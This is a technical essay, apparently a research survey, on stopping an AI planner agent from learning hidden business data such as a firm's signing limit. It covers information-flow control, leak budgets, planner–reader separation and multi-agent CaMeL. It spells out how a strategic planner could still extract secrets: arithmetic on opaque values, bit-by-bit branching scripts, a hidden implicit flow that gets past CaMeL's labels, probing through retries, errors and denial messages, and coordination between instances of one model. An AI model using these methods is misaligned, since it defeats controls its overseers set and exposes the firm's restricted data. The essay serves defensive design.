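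Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show that careless endorsements create a new weakness. If a password checker accepts a secret value as a guess, faulty or malicious code can pass it the stored password and let in an attacker who doesn't know it. In another example, a sealed-bid auction, Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" and win at the lowest possible price. Cecchetti and colleagues propose a rule called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse information only if whoever supplied it could have read it. They combine this rule with robust declassification in a condition they call nonmalleable information flow.

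A planner that works with hidden values could use Bob's trick. Suppose it writes a script, as in CaMeL, and one of its tools looks up the signing limit:

```
limit = get_signing_limit()
submit_order("gaskets", total=limit - 1)
```

The planner never learns the limit, but its order still comes in just below that limit. Hiding the value doesn't prevent this, because the planner can use a number without reading it. Transparent endorsement would prevent it, because the planner supplied a total based on a value it couldn't read. The firm could still let the planner forward an approver's address to the mail tool unaltered, because the address comes from the manual, not the planner.

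Robust declassification doesn't limit how much a system releases. A program that shows everyone the entire approvals manual is robust, because no attacker can make it release more than it already does. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore treat what is released, who controls the release, where it happens, and when it happens as separate dimensions of a policy. Their credit card policy limited what each release contained but not who controlled it.

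### Keeping a ledger

To limit the total, the program can deduct log₂ *n* bits from a budget for each answer with *n* possible values, and stop answering when the budget runs out. A refusal is also an answer, so it has to count as one of the *n* values.

With a budget of *b* bits, the planner can receive at most 2ᵇ different sequences of answers. If the secret is equally likely to be any of *m* values, the planner's chance of guessing it is at most 2ᵇ/*m*. Six yes-or-no answers about a six-digit account number give the planner at most a 64 in 1,000,000 chance of guessing it, but six answers could fully reveal a signing limit that has only eight plausible values.

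In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built a ledger for free text. They want people to be able to use a powerful cloud model on a private document without uploading it. They limit what the cloud model and its operator learn, and their guarantees hold even if the model or operator is malicious. Their problem is therefore much closer to limiting a planner's knowledge than most work on prompt injection is.

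In some existing systems, a small model on the user's device reads the document and drafts the next few words of the answer, and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. Rejected drafts can leak the document's contents. Suppose a user with $12,480 in the bank asks whether there is enough for a $5,000 transfer. The small model has the bank statement, so it drafts a yes that mentions the balance. The cloud model has only the question, so it rejects the draft and answers that it depends on the balance. The answer omits the amount, but the cloud has already received it. Yuan and colleagues tested this by hiding a random six-digit code in documents and asking for it in 48 sessions. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five sessions the cloud received it in a rejected draft.

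Their own system, ADLER, exchanges different messages:

1. The user's device sends the cloud model a public version of the task, such as the question alone.
2. The cloud model writes a continuation, and sends its probabilities for the 64 likeliest tokens at each position.
3. The device adjusts these probabilities toward the tokens that its small model favors after reading the document, then draws a token.
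4. At the first token that differs from the cloud model's, or after eight tokens, the device sends back the answer so far, and the cloud model continues from there.

The cloud receives only the public version and pieces of the answer that the user will see. Yuan and colleagues prove that the contents of these messages reveal nothing about the document beyond what is in the answer, but the proof doesn't cover the timing of the messages.

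The ledger then limits the answer itself. For each token, the device measures how far its adjusted probabilities are from a reference based only on the cloud model's output. It deducts that distance from a budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and makes smaller adjustments as the budget shrinks.

Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on 300 school math problems, hiding every number from the cloud model. The table gives the results with the smaller of their two local models.

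| Method | Correct answers | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 2.4% | None |
| Small model alone | 41.0% | None |
| Program written by the cloud model and run on the device | 69.1% | None |
| ADLER with a budget of 16 nats | 2.4% | 16 nats |
| ADLER without a budget | 83.4% | 72 nats |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 91.8% | Not applicable |

A budget of 16 nats removed the whole benefit. In a separate run, 64 nats preserved about two-thirds of it. The program in the third row works much like a CaMeL script. The cloud model writes code with placeholders for the numbers, and the device runs the code on the real numbers and sends nothing back. Yuan and colleagues recommend this method for arithmetic to anyone who can't accept ADLER's leakage.

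The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing the code is at most 0.34. With 16 nats the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The code never appeared in an answer at either budget, but at 16 nats this is only an observation from 48 sessions. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 would require a budget of 0.006 nats, and the answer could then barely use the secret. Budgets also add up across answers, so four answers at 4 nats each bring the bound to 1. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document.

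Four nats are about 5.8 bits, slightly less than six yes-or-no answers, yet the bound on the chance of guessing a six-digit code is 0.34 for the four nats and 0.000064 for the six answers. The gap is so large because ADLER's ledger limits only the average amount revealed. A system could stay within 4 nats by revealing the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise, whereas six yes-or-no answers are never enough to convey a whole six-digit code. Typed answers are therefore better suited than free text to limiting knowledge, as long as the program counts them.

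The engineering firm would still find it difficult to choose a budget. If the assistant handles 30 orders a month and learns whether each one needs a second signature, it uses up a 20-bit budget in about three weeks. If the firm renews the budget every month, a planner that chooses its own questions can find the signing limit before the first renewal. The firm would do better to leave signatures to the order tool and use the budget only when the assistant is stuck.

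The ledger also has to cover every assistant that can ask about the same document. If five assistants have 4 bits each and can read each other's notes, their combined 20 bits are enough to find a six-digit account number.

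## Planner and reader as two instances of one model

Every typed answer comes from a reader that has seen all of the hidden text. The reader is often a second instance of the planner's model, with the same weights running separately on a different context. Using the same model for both roles matters little for prompt injection but a great deal when the designers want to keep the model itself uninformed.

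### A reader that designers can afford to lose

Jacob and colleagues trace the two-model pattern to operating systems, where a parent process keeps the sensitive permissions and its child processes can use them only through a narrow interface. An attacker who takes over a child process gets only what that interface offers.

Willison applied the same principle to the reader, which has no tools. He expected it to have "the potential to go rogue at any moment", but even an attacker who chooses every word it writes can't add a tool call.

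A hijacked reader can still show text to the user. Willison gives the example of an injection that makes the reader encode private data and ask the user to paste the encoded text into an outside website, an attack that works only if the user does so.

When the aim is to limit knowledge, the reader is no longer expendable, because it holds the barred content while the planner holds the tools, and the design works only if the content and the tools stay apart. In the injection setting, designers have good reason to trust the planner more than the reader, since hostile text reaches only the reader. But the planner and reader share the same weights, so they also share any disposition in those weights. A model that would look for the signing limit as the planner may well pass it on as the reader. Even a reader that is only trying to help might pass it on if a request mentioned a stuck order.

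### Which instances may see the manual

The designer first has to decide whether success means that no instance of the model sees the barred content or, less strictly, that no instance with tools sees it.

| Design | Does any instance read the manual? | Does an instance with tools read it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clearance that applies to every instance | No | No |
| Opaque variables without a reader | No | No |
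| Signature rules inside a tool's code | No | No |
| CaMeL, when its script sends the manual to a reader | Yes | No |
| A reader that gives typed answers | Yes | No, but it receives facts from the manual |
| Twin Agent | Yes | No, but it receives short hints about the manual |

The looser aim is enough if the danger comes from combining knowledge with the means to act. For example, a reader that has the signing limit but no mailbox can't send an invoice.

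Separating the planner from the reader is not enough if the reader's words influence people. Suppose an engineer asks why an order is stuck, and a reader summarizes the relevant page of the manual. The engineer is then taking advice from an instance that has read about the firm's controls, and the designers can't be sure the advice is neutral. Showing the engineer the page itself would avoid this. The strict aim of keeping restricted documents from every instance is more limiting, because it rules out any task in which a model has to interpret one.

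### Requests to the reader

Designers have put nearly all their restrictions on what the reader sends back to the planner. Jacob and colleagues describe the flow from planner to reader as "unrestricted", and in Willison's design the planner writes the reader's prompt in free text. This is reasonable for defending against injection, because the planner is trusted and the reader can't act on what it receives.

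When the planner is untrusted, the request matters as much as the reply, and checking the form of the reply does not catch the problems a request can cause. For example, if the planner wrote a list with the items "under 1,000", "1,000 to 5,000" and "over 5,000", a reply of "item 2", meaningless without the list, reveals that the signing limit is between 1,000 and 5,000. A request can also describe the planner's task and what is holding it up, which helps the reader work out which information would be most useful to the planner.

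### What a short reply can mean

A yes or no carries at most one bit, however much the two instances have in common, but one bit can still do a lot of harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a small leak can be assumed to do little harm only if the sender isn't strategic. A strategic sender, unlike an ordinary program that leaks data, has reason to choose the most damaging part. If the receiver already agrees with the sender on which fact matters most, the message only has to give that fact's value.

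According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked information also limits the harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is too small to convey the harmful fact.

A designer who worries about strategic models can't assume the first condition, and the second is hard to defend for two instances of one model. That leaves limiting the channel's capacity. Allowing only a few yes-or-no answers protects a six-digit account number, but a single answer can reveal whether anyone will review a particular order, because that is at most one bit of information.

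*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much models share. The study asked models to choose items from short lists, such as five times of the week, both freely with no partner and with the aim of matching an unseen partner. It compared their answers with those of about 50 people in each of two cities. In the table, 1 is the agreement expected from random choice, and higher scores mean more agreement.

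| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Choose freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Choose freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The Llama models agreed about twice as often as chance even without being asked to, while people choosing freely agreed only slightly more often than chance. Some of the models' agreement comes from crude habits, such as choosing the first item on a list. The models also had trouble when the natural choice depended on local culture, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Choosing the same evening is very different from passing on a signing limit, so this is evidence of shared defaults, not of collusion. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) finds that model instances can convey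 information beyond the plain meaning of their messages.

### Hints fitted to the planner's context

Twin Agent, whose two instances Hu and colleagues call "nearly symmetric", deliberately increases what they share by giving the reader the planner's context. Let *c* be that context, *u* the hidden text, *h* the hint, and π the action that the model chooses. The reader's goal is to find a hint within the length limit that makes

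π(h, c) ≈ π(u, c)

In words, the planner should act as it would have acted after reading the hidden text. (The system only instructs the reader to aim for this and doesn't calculate the best hint.)

Suppose the planner has already worked out that either Maria or Tomas signs for gaskets. The reader can then settle the question with one name, whereas a planner that knew nothing about approvals would need a sentence. Because the message adds to what the planner already has, each character is more useful for the task and also reveals more about the manual.

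A planner that handles every order just as it would after reading the manual has, for practical purposes, learned the rules, so this goal conflicts with limiting what it knows. Hu and colleagues tested how well the hints achieved the goal in bug fixing by having a language model compare runs at ten checkpoints. In the examples they show, the planner with hints stayed much closer to the undefended agent's course than a planner without them.

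A designer could show the reader only a fixed description of the task instead of the planner's context. The hints would then have to be longer, or they would help less.

### Ways to restore the separation

The firm could use a different model as the reader. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed with each other substantially more than models in a mixed group did, so this should reduce what the planner and reader share. Some overlap would remain, since the mixed group still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. An instruction to consider local culture also made different models agree more, which suggests that a second model helps most when the planner can't write its own requests. The firm would have to pay for and test the second model, which might be a worse reader.

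The designer could also use ordinary code instead of a model as the reader. Schroeder de Witt recalls a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives private data to a service program, which then sends a bill to its owner, and the program could hide some of the data in the exact amount. One remedy is to have the customer calculate the bill and the owner accept or reject it. For the engineering firm, the equivalent is an extractor that looks up the approver in a table or copies a number from a fixed place on a form. No model reads the manual, so this meets the strict aim. But somebody has to turn the manual's rules into a table first, and ordinary code would be of little use on the e-mail about the failed weld test.

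When only a model can interpret the text, the developer can write the questions in advance. Willison describes a design in which a separate instance reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. To restore separation, the program should send the reader the developer's question and the document, and nothing that the planner wrote. This takes a lot of preparation. Jacob and colleagues had to design a separate answer format for each of their three agents. The planner also can't get answers to questions the developer didn't anticipate.

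The program can start each reader call from the same fixed context, which is easy to write with the *fork* and *clear* commands of Garby and colleagues. The reader then can't combine facts from several documents or adapt its replies to earlier exchanges. It also can't compare documents that arrive in separate calls or answer a follow-up question, so the program has to send the same text again. Clearing the reader's context doesn't change the shared weights, and the planner still has its own record of earlier answers.

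Finally, the program can choose at random among replies that serve the task equally well. If the reader picks one of eight delivery slots, its choice can carry up to 3 bits. If the task depends only on whether the delivery comes in the morning or the afternoon, the program can keep that part of the reply and draw a slot at random from that half of the day, which leaves at most 1 bit. However, somebody must decide which replies are equivalent, and the planner loses any good reason the reader had for its choice. With free text, a model would have to reword every reply. Schroeder de Witt cites research that found even simple rewording significantly reduced performance. Rewording also preserves the meaning, which may be what reveals the fact.

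The engineering firm could combine several of these measures. When an order is stuck, the program could start a fresh reader from a different model family, ask it only whether the order needs another signature, and deduct the answer from the ledger.

### When one agent calls another

Systems with several agents have more places where information can cross from one model instance to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools and CaMeL protects every agent. In their example, a user asks the parent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack:

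1. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a hidden instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. Its planner doesn't see them.
2. The parent's script has a reader summarize the records, then inserts the summary into a request to a notification agent. The parent's planner doesn't see the records either.
3. The notification agent treats the request as coming from its user. Its planner therefore reads the hidden instruction and writes a script that also e-mails the outsider.

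Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such system has this weakness if it has more than one agent, a tool that returns untrusted data, and users who can ask an agent to use one tool's result in its next call.

A fact can reach the planner in the same way without an attacker. If the parent's script inserted a summary of the approvals manual, the notification agent's planner would read the signing limit.

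Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call into a *message* and *variables*. The child's planner reads the message, and the interpreter is supposed to reject any message that depends on a tool result. Values from tools go into the variables, which the child's script can use without showing them to its planner. This rule suits keeping secrets as well as blocking injection because it covers every tool result, trusted or not. It would therefore keep the manual from the child's planner, even though the manual is trusted.

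On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

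The guarantee assumes that each agent already keeps untrusted data from changing its own plan, and that each child has only one parent and treats it as a trusted user. The benchmark tests used the same model as planner and reader in every agent.

Trusting the parent is a problem if the planners themselves aren't trusted. The parent's planner is allowed to put anything in its message to the child that didn't come from a tool. If the finance director tells a purchasing assistant the signing limit, and that assistant then calls the engineering assistant, the message can include the limit. To prevent this, the program would have to label each message with everything in the parent planner's context and check the label against the child's clearance. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave confining strategic agents to future work.

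### Whether coordination is likely

The published tests of these systems are poor evidence that planners and readers rarely work together against the people who built them, because the scores don't measure whether a reader's answer gave the planner more information than the question called for. Some designers will object that planners and readers show little sign of working together this way in ordinary use, and that may be true.

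The objection does affect what a firm should fix first. If its tool descriptions name the finance director, it should probably rewrite them before paying for a second model. But a guarantee should not rest on how current models tend to behave, because that behavior could change when the firm replaces the model. Schroeder de Witt also argues that strategic communication draws on some of the abilities that make agents valuable, such as planning and predicting what others will do.

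A designer who wants to avoid assumptions about how well the planner and reader coordinate can treat them as a single party that has read the manual and has tools, but whose halves can communicate only through the reader's replies. If the planner has no other way to get information from the reader, the ledger limits how much the planner can learn, however well they coordinate.

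## Branches, errors and refusals as sources of knowledge

A planner learns from what happens to its own requests as well as from the reader's replies, but a ledger counts only the replies. Suppose the engineering assistant submits an order for 6,000 and gets the reply "awaiting second signature", then submits one for 4,000 and gets "submitted". The assistant has learned that the signing limit is between 4,000 and 6,000, although no reader or tool reported the limit.

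### Copying a secret and branching on it

Let `limit` be the hidden signing limit, and let `note` be a variable that the planner can read. A program can reveal the limit in either of these ways:

```
note := limit
if total > limit then note := "two signatures" else note := "one signature"
```

The first line is an explicit flow, in which the program copies a value or something calculated from it. The second line is an implicit flow. It copies nothing from `limit`, but `limit` determines which branch runs, and that branch affects the value of `note`.

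Many security tools use taint tracking, which follows only explicit flows. Perl and Ruby have it built in, and TaintDroid uses it to catch phone apps that send the user's location to third parties. According to *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, developers accept this limit because control flow is hard to track, especially in languages where the effects of an untaken branch are difficult to predict.

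How much this gap matters depends on who wrote the program. In *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009) observe that implicit flows are often harmless in nonmalicious code, because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. Their initial studies covered industrial code for secure logging and cleaning up data. An attacker who writes the code can exploit implicit flows, so a defense against malicious code has to track them.

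A short loop shows the difference. An ordinary program tests a secret only when its job requires it, but someone who wants to leak the secret can test every binary digit:

```
for i = 0 to 13:
    if digit(limit, i) = 1 then copy[i] := 1 else copy[i] := 0
```

This copies any limit up to 16,383 without a single explicit flow. A taint tracker would label the copy "open".

*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 programs with known security problems. Tracking explicit flows was enough to detect most of the problems. The problems it missed were all among ten programs that identify visitors by their browser settings or find out which sites they have visited. These ten were also the only programs in the study whose authors might have meant harm. The sample isn't representative of JavaScript in general, but the result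 fits the distinction that Russo and colleagues draw.

### The planner writes the code

Defenses against prompt injection can treat the agent's plan as nonmalicious code. In CaMeL, the planner writes a script to help the user, and an outsider controls only some of the data the script handles. The script branches only where the task requires it, so an outsider can learn only what those branches happen to reveal.

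When the planner itself may be looking for information, the same script is potentially malicious code, because the planner can choose each test for what the result will reveal. This also applies to FIDES. It has no script, but its planner picks each tool call after seeing the outcome of the previous one, so it is in effect writing a program one line at a time.

Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, describe a similar choice for leaks that occur when a program fails to finish. Untrusted code needs a strict rule, while a weaker, more practical rule is enough for code that is trusted not to exploit such leaks aggressively. They note that neither rule suits a system that mixes both kinds of code. The engineering firm's system does mix them, because the firm wrote the order tool and the planner writes the script that calls it.

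### Explicit secrecy

Schoepe and colleagues wanted to state exactly what taint tracking guarantees. They call the property explicit secrecy.

Run a program once and record the assignments and outputs it performs, leaving out the tests that led to them. This gives a procedure *f* without branches, which can start from any memory. Write s ~ s₀ if two starting memories have the same public values, and out(f, s) for what *f* outputs when it starts from *s*. Someone who sees the output for s₀ can narrow the possible starting memories down to this set:

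k(s₀, f) = { s : s ~ s₀ and out(f, s) = out(f, s₀) }

The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every *f* recorded from one of its runs and every s₀,

k(s₀, f) = { s : s ~ s₀ }

In words, the output of the recorded steps never rules out a possible secret. (This version leaves out a condition that Schoepe and colleagues need for machine code, where a program can read its own instructions as data.)

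The following program has the property. It is adapted from an example by Schoepe and colleagues that tests whether a hidden number is zero:

```
if total > limit then reply := 2 else reply := 1
output reply
```

For a large order, the recorded steps set the reply to 2 and output it. For a small order, they output 1. Neither sequence's output depends on the limit, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who knows the total and sees the output learns whether the total exceeds the limit.

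This program violates noninterference, the property that changing hidden inputs changes nothing an observer can see. But explicit secrecy is not simply a weaker version of noninterference, because a program can satisfy noninterference and still violate explicit secrecy. One example is a program that outputs a hidden number if that number is zero, and otherwise outputs the constant 0. Its output is always 0, but on one branch it outputs the hidden number itself.

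Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for the labeled loop on which FIDES builds. Their proof treats the model as a deterministic function and doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the choice and order of tool calls, or from timing and network packet sizes. They considered noninterference too restrictive because, once an agent had called a tool that may read secret data, it would essentially be forbidden from calling any tool that may write public data. For example, a purchasing assistant that had opened the approvals manual could no longer update a public delivery calendar, even with a date unrelated to the manual.

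That is a sensible compromise when the agent is cooperative and the observer is an outsider, but a poor one if the purchasing assistant wants to tell the engineering assistant the signing limit. If the purchasing assistant has two tools that take no arguments, and the engineering assistant can see which one it uses, each call conveys one bit. Thirteen calls are then enough to convey a limit of 5,000. Garby and colleagues make the related criticism that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through control can then be efficient. This applies to a language model's context, where any text may influence the next tool call.

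### The branch that CaMeL did not take

CaMeL does track some implicit flows. If a script tests a secret and then calls a tool inside the branch, the interpreter treats the call as depending on the secret and can block it. Garby and colleagues found a way around this, using a trick that Fenton described in 1974. Their example leaks whether a bank balance is above a threshold. Here is the same trick with the signing limit, where `write_note` writes to a file that the planner may read and accepts only open data:

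```
two = True
tmp = True
if total > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: two = False
if two: write_note("over the limit")
```

The variables `two` and `tmp` both start with the label "open". CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch it actually takes, which has these results:

| | Total above the limit | Total not above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| After the test on the limit | `tmp` is False, restricted | `tmp` is True, open |
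| After the test on `tmp` | `two` is True, open | `two` is False, open |
| After the test on `two` | The script writes the note | The script writes nothing |

In the left column, the restricted test on `tmp` fails, so the script skips the assignment to `two` and the interpreter never changes the label on `two`. In the right column, `tmp` is still open, so the interpreter does not restrict `two` when the script assigns to it. In both cases, `two` ends up open and its value reveals whether the total is above the limit.

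Staicu and colleagues call this a hidden implicit flow, because the information comes from an assignment that didn't happen. Only five of their 56 programs contained any, and they found no evidence that tracking these flows would reveal further security problems. A developer could reasonably ignore them in ordinary code, but a strategic planner could write one on purpose.

### Stopping the program before the leak

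Garby and colleagues fix this with a rule called no-sensitive-upgrade, which they credit to Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*. Let *p* be the join of the labels on all the tests that the program is currently inside, and let ℓ be the label of the variable it is about to change. The program may go ahead only if

p ⊑ ℓ

Otherwise it stops. In the script above, it would stop at `tmp = False`, because the test is restricted and `tmp` is open. If the total isn't above the limit, the script runs to the end and writes nothing. In either case, no open variable holds the answer.

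Garby and colleagues apply the same rule to conversations with a model. In one example, a program tells a model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program tells the model to set *x* to true. It then asks for *x*. Their interpreter stops the program at the message inside the branch, because the conversation is public and the test is secret. A designer who wants to keep a planner uninformed needs this rule, because without it a script could use restricted data to decide whether to send the planner a message.

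The rule also stops harmless programs. For example, a program might set *y* to true, set it to false if a secret is true, then set it back to true and return it. The result would always be true, but the rule stops the program whenever the secret is true. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, therefore propose a third label, "partially leaked", for variables such as *y*. The program may continue until it branches on a variable with this label. A programmer can prevent that stop by marking the variable private on every run, just before the branch.

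Austin and Flanagan suggest automatically finding where these marks belong by observing many runs of a program before turning on enforcement. This works for a web application with many users but is less useful for a planner that writes a new script for every task.

In the programs that Staicu and colleagues studied, tracking implicit flows also increased the buildup of sensitive labels by over 40% compared with tracking explicit flows alone, and it required tracking about 2.5 times as many operations. The engineering firm could limit both increases by using strict tracking only for scripts that a planner writes, and a less demanding method for tools that its own programmers wrote and reviewed.

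### What a stopped program reveals

Stopping the script protects the variable, but the stop itself can reveal information. If the planner learns that its script stopped at `tmp = False`, it can infer that the total is above the limit.

Many information-flow systems accept this. They guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference, which lets a secret influence whether a program finishes but nothing else. The usual justification is that finishing or not finishing reveals at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, show that this is wrong for programs that produce output along the way. Their example, with the signing limit as the secret, looks like this:

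```
for i = 0 to 10000:
    output i
    if i = limit: loop forever
```

The last number that appears is the limit. Standard analysis tools accept programs like this one because the outer loop doesn't depend on the secret, and the branch that depends on it neither assigns nor outputs anything. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule doesn't prevent the leak either, since the branch changes no variable. A crash or an uncaught error would reveal the limit as well as an endless loop does.

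Askarov and colleagues also prove a limit on such leaks. A program that satisfies the property can leak a secret no faster than by trying the possible values one after another, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the secret's length. This protects a long random key very well but does little for a signing limit of 5,000, which the program above reveals after 5,001 lines of output, or a six-digit account number, which takes at most a million lines.

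CaMeL's other flaw, that it doesn't track the retry loop around its interpreter, makes even this search unnecessary. Suppose the planner writes:

```
if limit > 5000: write_note("hello")
```

If the limit is above 5,000, the interpreter reaches `write_note` inside a restricted branch and blocks it, so the script fails. Otherwise, the script finishes. No note appears in either case, but the planner gets a request for another script only after a failure, which reveals whether the limit is above 5,000. By trying other numbers, the planner can find a limit up to 10,000 in 14 scripts, just as it could with 14 yes-or-no questions, whereas counting upward takes thousands of lines. CaMeL's censoring of error messages doesn't prevent this search, because the planner can infer the answer from the failure alone.

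Garby and colleagues point out that one leaked bit would be unremarkable and the breach comes from unlimited repetition of the test. Their own agent keeps its retry loop inside the tracked language, which is why it has to practice on invented data. Their noninterference theorem is termination-insensitive too, so a firm that used their agent would still have to monitor what happens outside it. If a scheduler restarted each failed task and reported the failure to the planner, it would recreate CaMeL's loop outside the verified program.

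### What a planner can observe

Everything a planner observes reaches it as text in its context. In current agents, that text includes several signals that can depend on hidden data:

| What appears in the context | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A message that the program denied a call | The label of the data or of the context |
| An error, or a request to try again | Which branch the script took |
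| The number of results | How many approvers or matching payments exist |
| A variable name in place of text | That the hidden item has a stricter label than the context |
| A time stamp or a time-out | How long a tool took |

Denials are especially useful to a planner trying to learn something. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, the loop ends when a call violates a policy. In the version they tested, the program blocks the call and reports this to the planner instead of returning the tool's result, so the planner can recover and continue.

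For most policies, such a message reveals only labels, but labels can be informative. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an e-mail from the addresses of its sender and recipients. Suppose the planner holds an e-mail about the auditors' visit as a hidden variable and tries to forward it to one colleague after another. Because data may go only to permitted readers, the program refuses unless the colleague was already on the e-mail. The planner could therefore work out who is involved in the audit without opening the e-mail. This method would be clumsy, because each successful attempt sends someone a second copy.

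Tools that check an order without submitting it would make probing much safer for the planner. They help an honest assistant avoid mistakes, but they also let a strategic one test as many totals as it likes without anyone receiving an odd order.

The appearance of a variable can also reveal information. If the firm labels data by source, the planner learns little, because it already knows which source it asked. But if the firm labels each e-mail by its content, the planner can tell from a single variable name among fifty readable messages which message is about payments. Similarly, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that if designers naively allow labels to change while a program runs, the labels themselves can become a channel that carries a lot of information.

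A planner can also draw conclusions from the fields that remain visible, as it did with the date of the New Year's gift. In another banking task, the user asked GPT-4o to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged a payment suspicious from its amount and changed the password without opening the hidden subject line.

Timing is probably less of a problem with a planner than with an outsider, because the text a language model receives doesn't show how long it took to arrive. The model can measure a tool's running time only if the program adds time stamps, reports time-outs or gives it access to a clock. Many coding agents have that access because they can run ordinary system commands.

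### Defenses designed for an outside observer

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose defenses against leaks through loop counts, errors and timing. In their loop-count example, the number of times a script fetches a web page equals a secret number, so anyone who can read the access logs learns the secret. They mostly consider outside observers like this one, and they report no tests of the defenses. The table assesses how much each defense would help against such an observer and against the planner.

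| Defense | Outsider who watches activity | Planner that reads its context |
|---|---|---|
| Block state-changing calls, or ask the user, in loops whose length depends on a secret | Helps | Helps if the program rejects the whole loop before it starts |
| Reject such loops or cap their length | Helps | Helps, but a capped loop still leaks a little |
| Combine repeated calls into one request | Helps | Helps if the result comes back under a single name |
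| Return a success-or-error record instead of raising an error | Helps if later steps look the same | Fails if the planner can read the record |
| Make success and failure follow the same steps in the same time | Helps | Helps if the final message is also the same |
| Remove precise clocks or add random delays | Random delays help somewhat | Removing clocks helps most |
| Extend sensitive operations to their longest possible running time | Helps | Helps if the planner can measure time |
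| Run tool calls in a fixed order and rhythm | Helps | Helps if the results also arrive in a fixed order |

Blocking only the calls inside a loop would be a mistake when the planner is the observer. If a secret number sets the loop's length and that number is zero, the script never reaches a call and nothing gets blocked, so the planner can distinguish zero from every other number. Rejecting any loop whose length carries a restricted label instead produces the same response whatever the number is.

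The success-or-error record changes most between the two settings. It prevents a script from crashing in a way outsiders might notice, and it lets the script handle both outcomes itself. But a planner that reads "error" in the record learns as much as it would from a crash, so the program has to store the record under a variable name, like any other restricted result.

Timing is a rare case where the planner is easier to restrict than an outsider, because the firm controls every clock the planner can consult, while an outsider has its own.

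### Errors that an honest assistant needs

The most complete protection is to give the planner the same reply whatever happens. If the order tool returned "received" for every order, the assistant would learn nothing about signatures however many orders it submitted, but it also couldn't tell when it had mistyped a part number.

In *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us*, Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues criticize existing fine-grained systems for assuming that a program may simply shut down when it detects a forbidden flow, which is unrealistic for a server that has to keep running. They identify two ingredients for safe recovery, labels that anyone may read and delayed exceptions. A delayed exception takes the place of a result so the program can continue. An agent could similarly store either a confirmation or an error in the variable #submit_order_0, and the planner could have the program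 show its contents to the engineer without knowing which it held. Readable labels would be safe here only if the labels themselves revealed no protected information.

The firm doesn't have to hide every error, because most involve only information that the assistant is allowed to have. The order tool could check the part number and the supplier first and report any mistakes in full. It would then check the signature rules and always reply "received".

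The sequence of these checks matters. If the tool checked signatures first, the assistant could submit an order with a deliberately wrong part number. An error about the part number would show that the order had passed the signature check, so the assistant would have tested a total without buying anything.

Even with this arrangement, an honest assistant loses something. When an order is waiting for a second signature, the assistant can't tell the engineer why it is late or whom to ask. The tests of FIDES give some idea of how well an agent can continue when the program does report its denials. Under attack and with GPT-4o, FIDES completed these shares of the tasks:

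| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without policy checks | 56.1% | 47.9% | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| With policy checks and reported denials | 64.0% | 37.9% | 56.9% | 41.9% |

The checks reduced the scores by less than three percentage points in banking and Slack, and the workspace score went up. Costa and colleagues say the denial messages allowed the agent to continue, but these figures don't show how much the scores would have fallen if the program had blocked the same calls silently.

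A tool could show the reason to the engineer instead, but the engineer would have to follow up. If the engineer doesn't, the assistant may conclude that the order got lost and submit it again, perhaps split into smaller orders in case the size was the problem. To someone reading the logs, that would look a lot like a search for the signing limit.

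## Guarantees that hold for every model and guarantees that need a cooperative one

If a firm cannot tell from its logs whether an assistant is confused or is searching for the signing limit, it needs guarantees that hold in both cases. Some protections in agent systems hold whatever the model outputs, and others hold only if the model behaves well. Let M be a model and S(M) the system that runs it. The two kinds of guarantee look like this:

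- For every M, the planner in S(M) does not learn the signing limit.
- For every M that reports truthfully, the planner in S(M) does not learn the signing limit.

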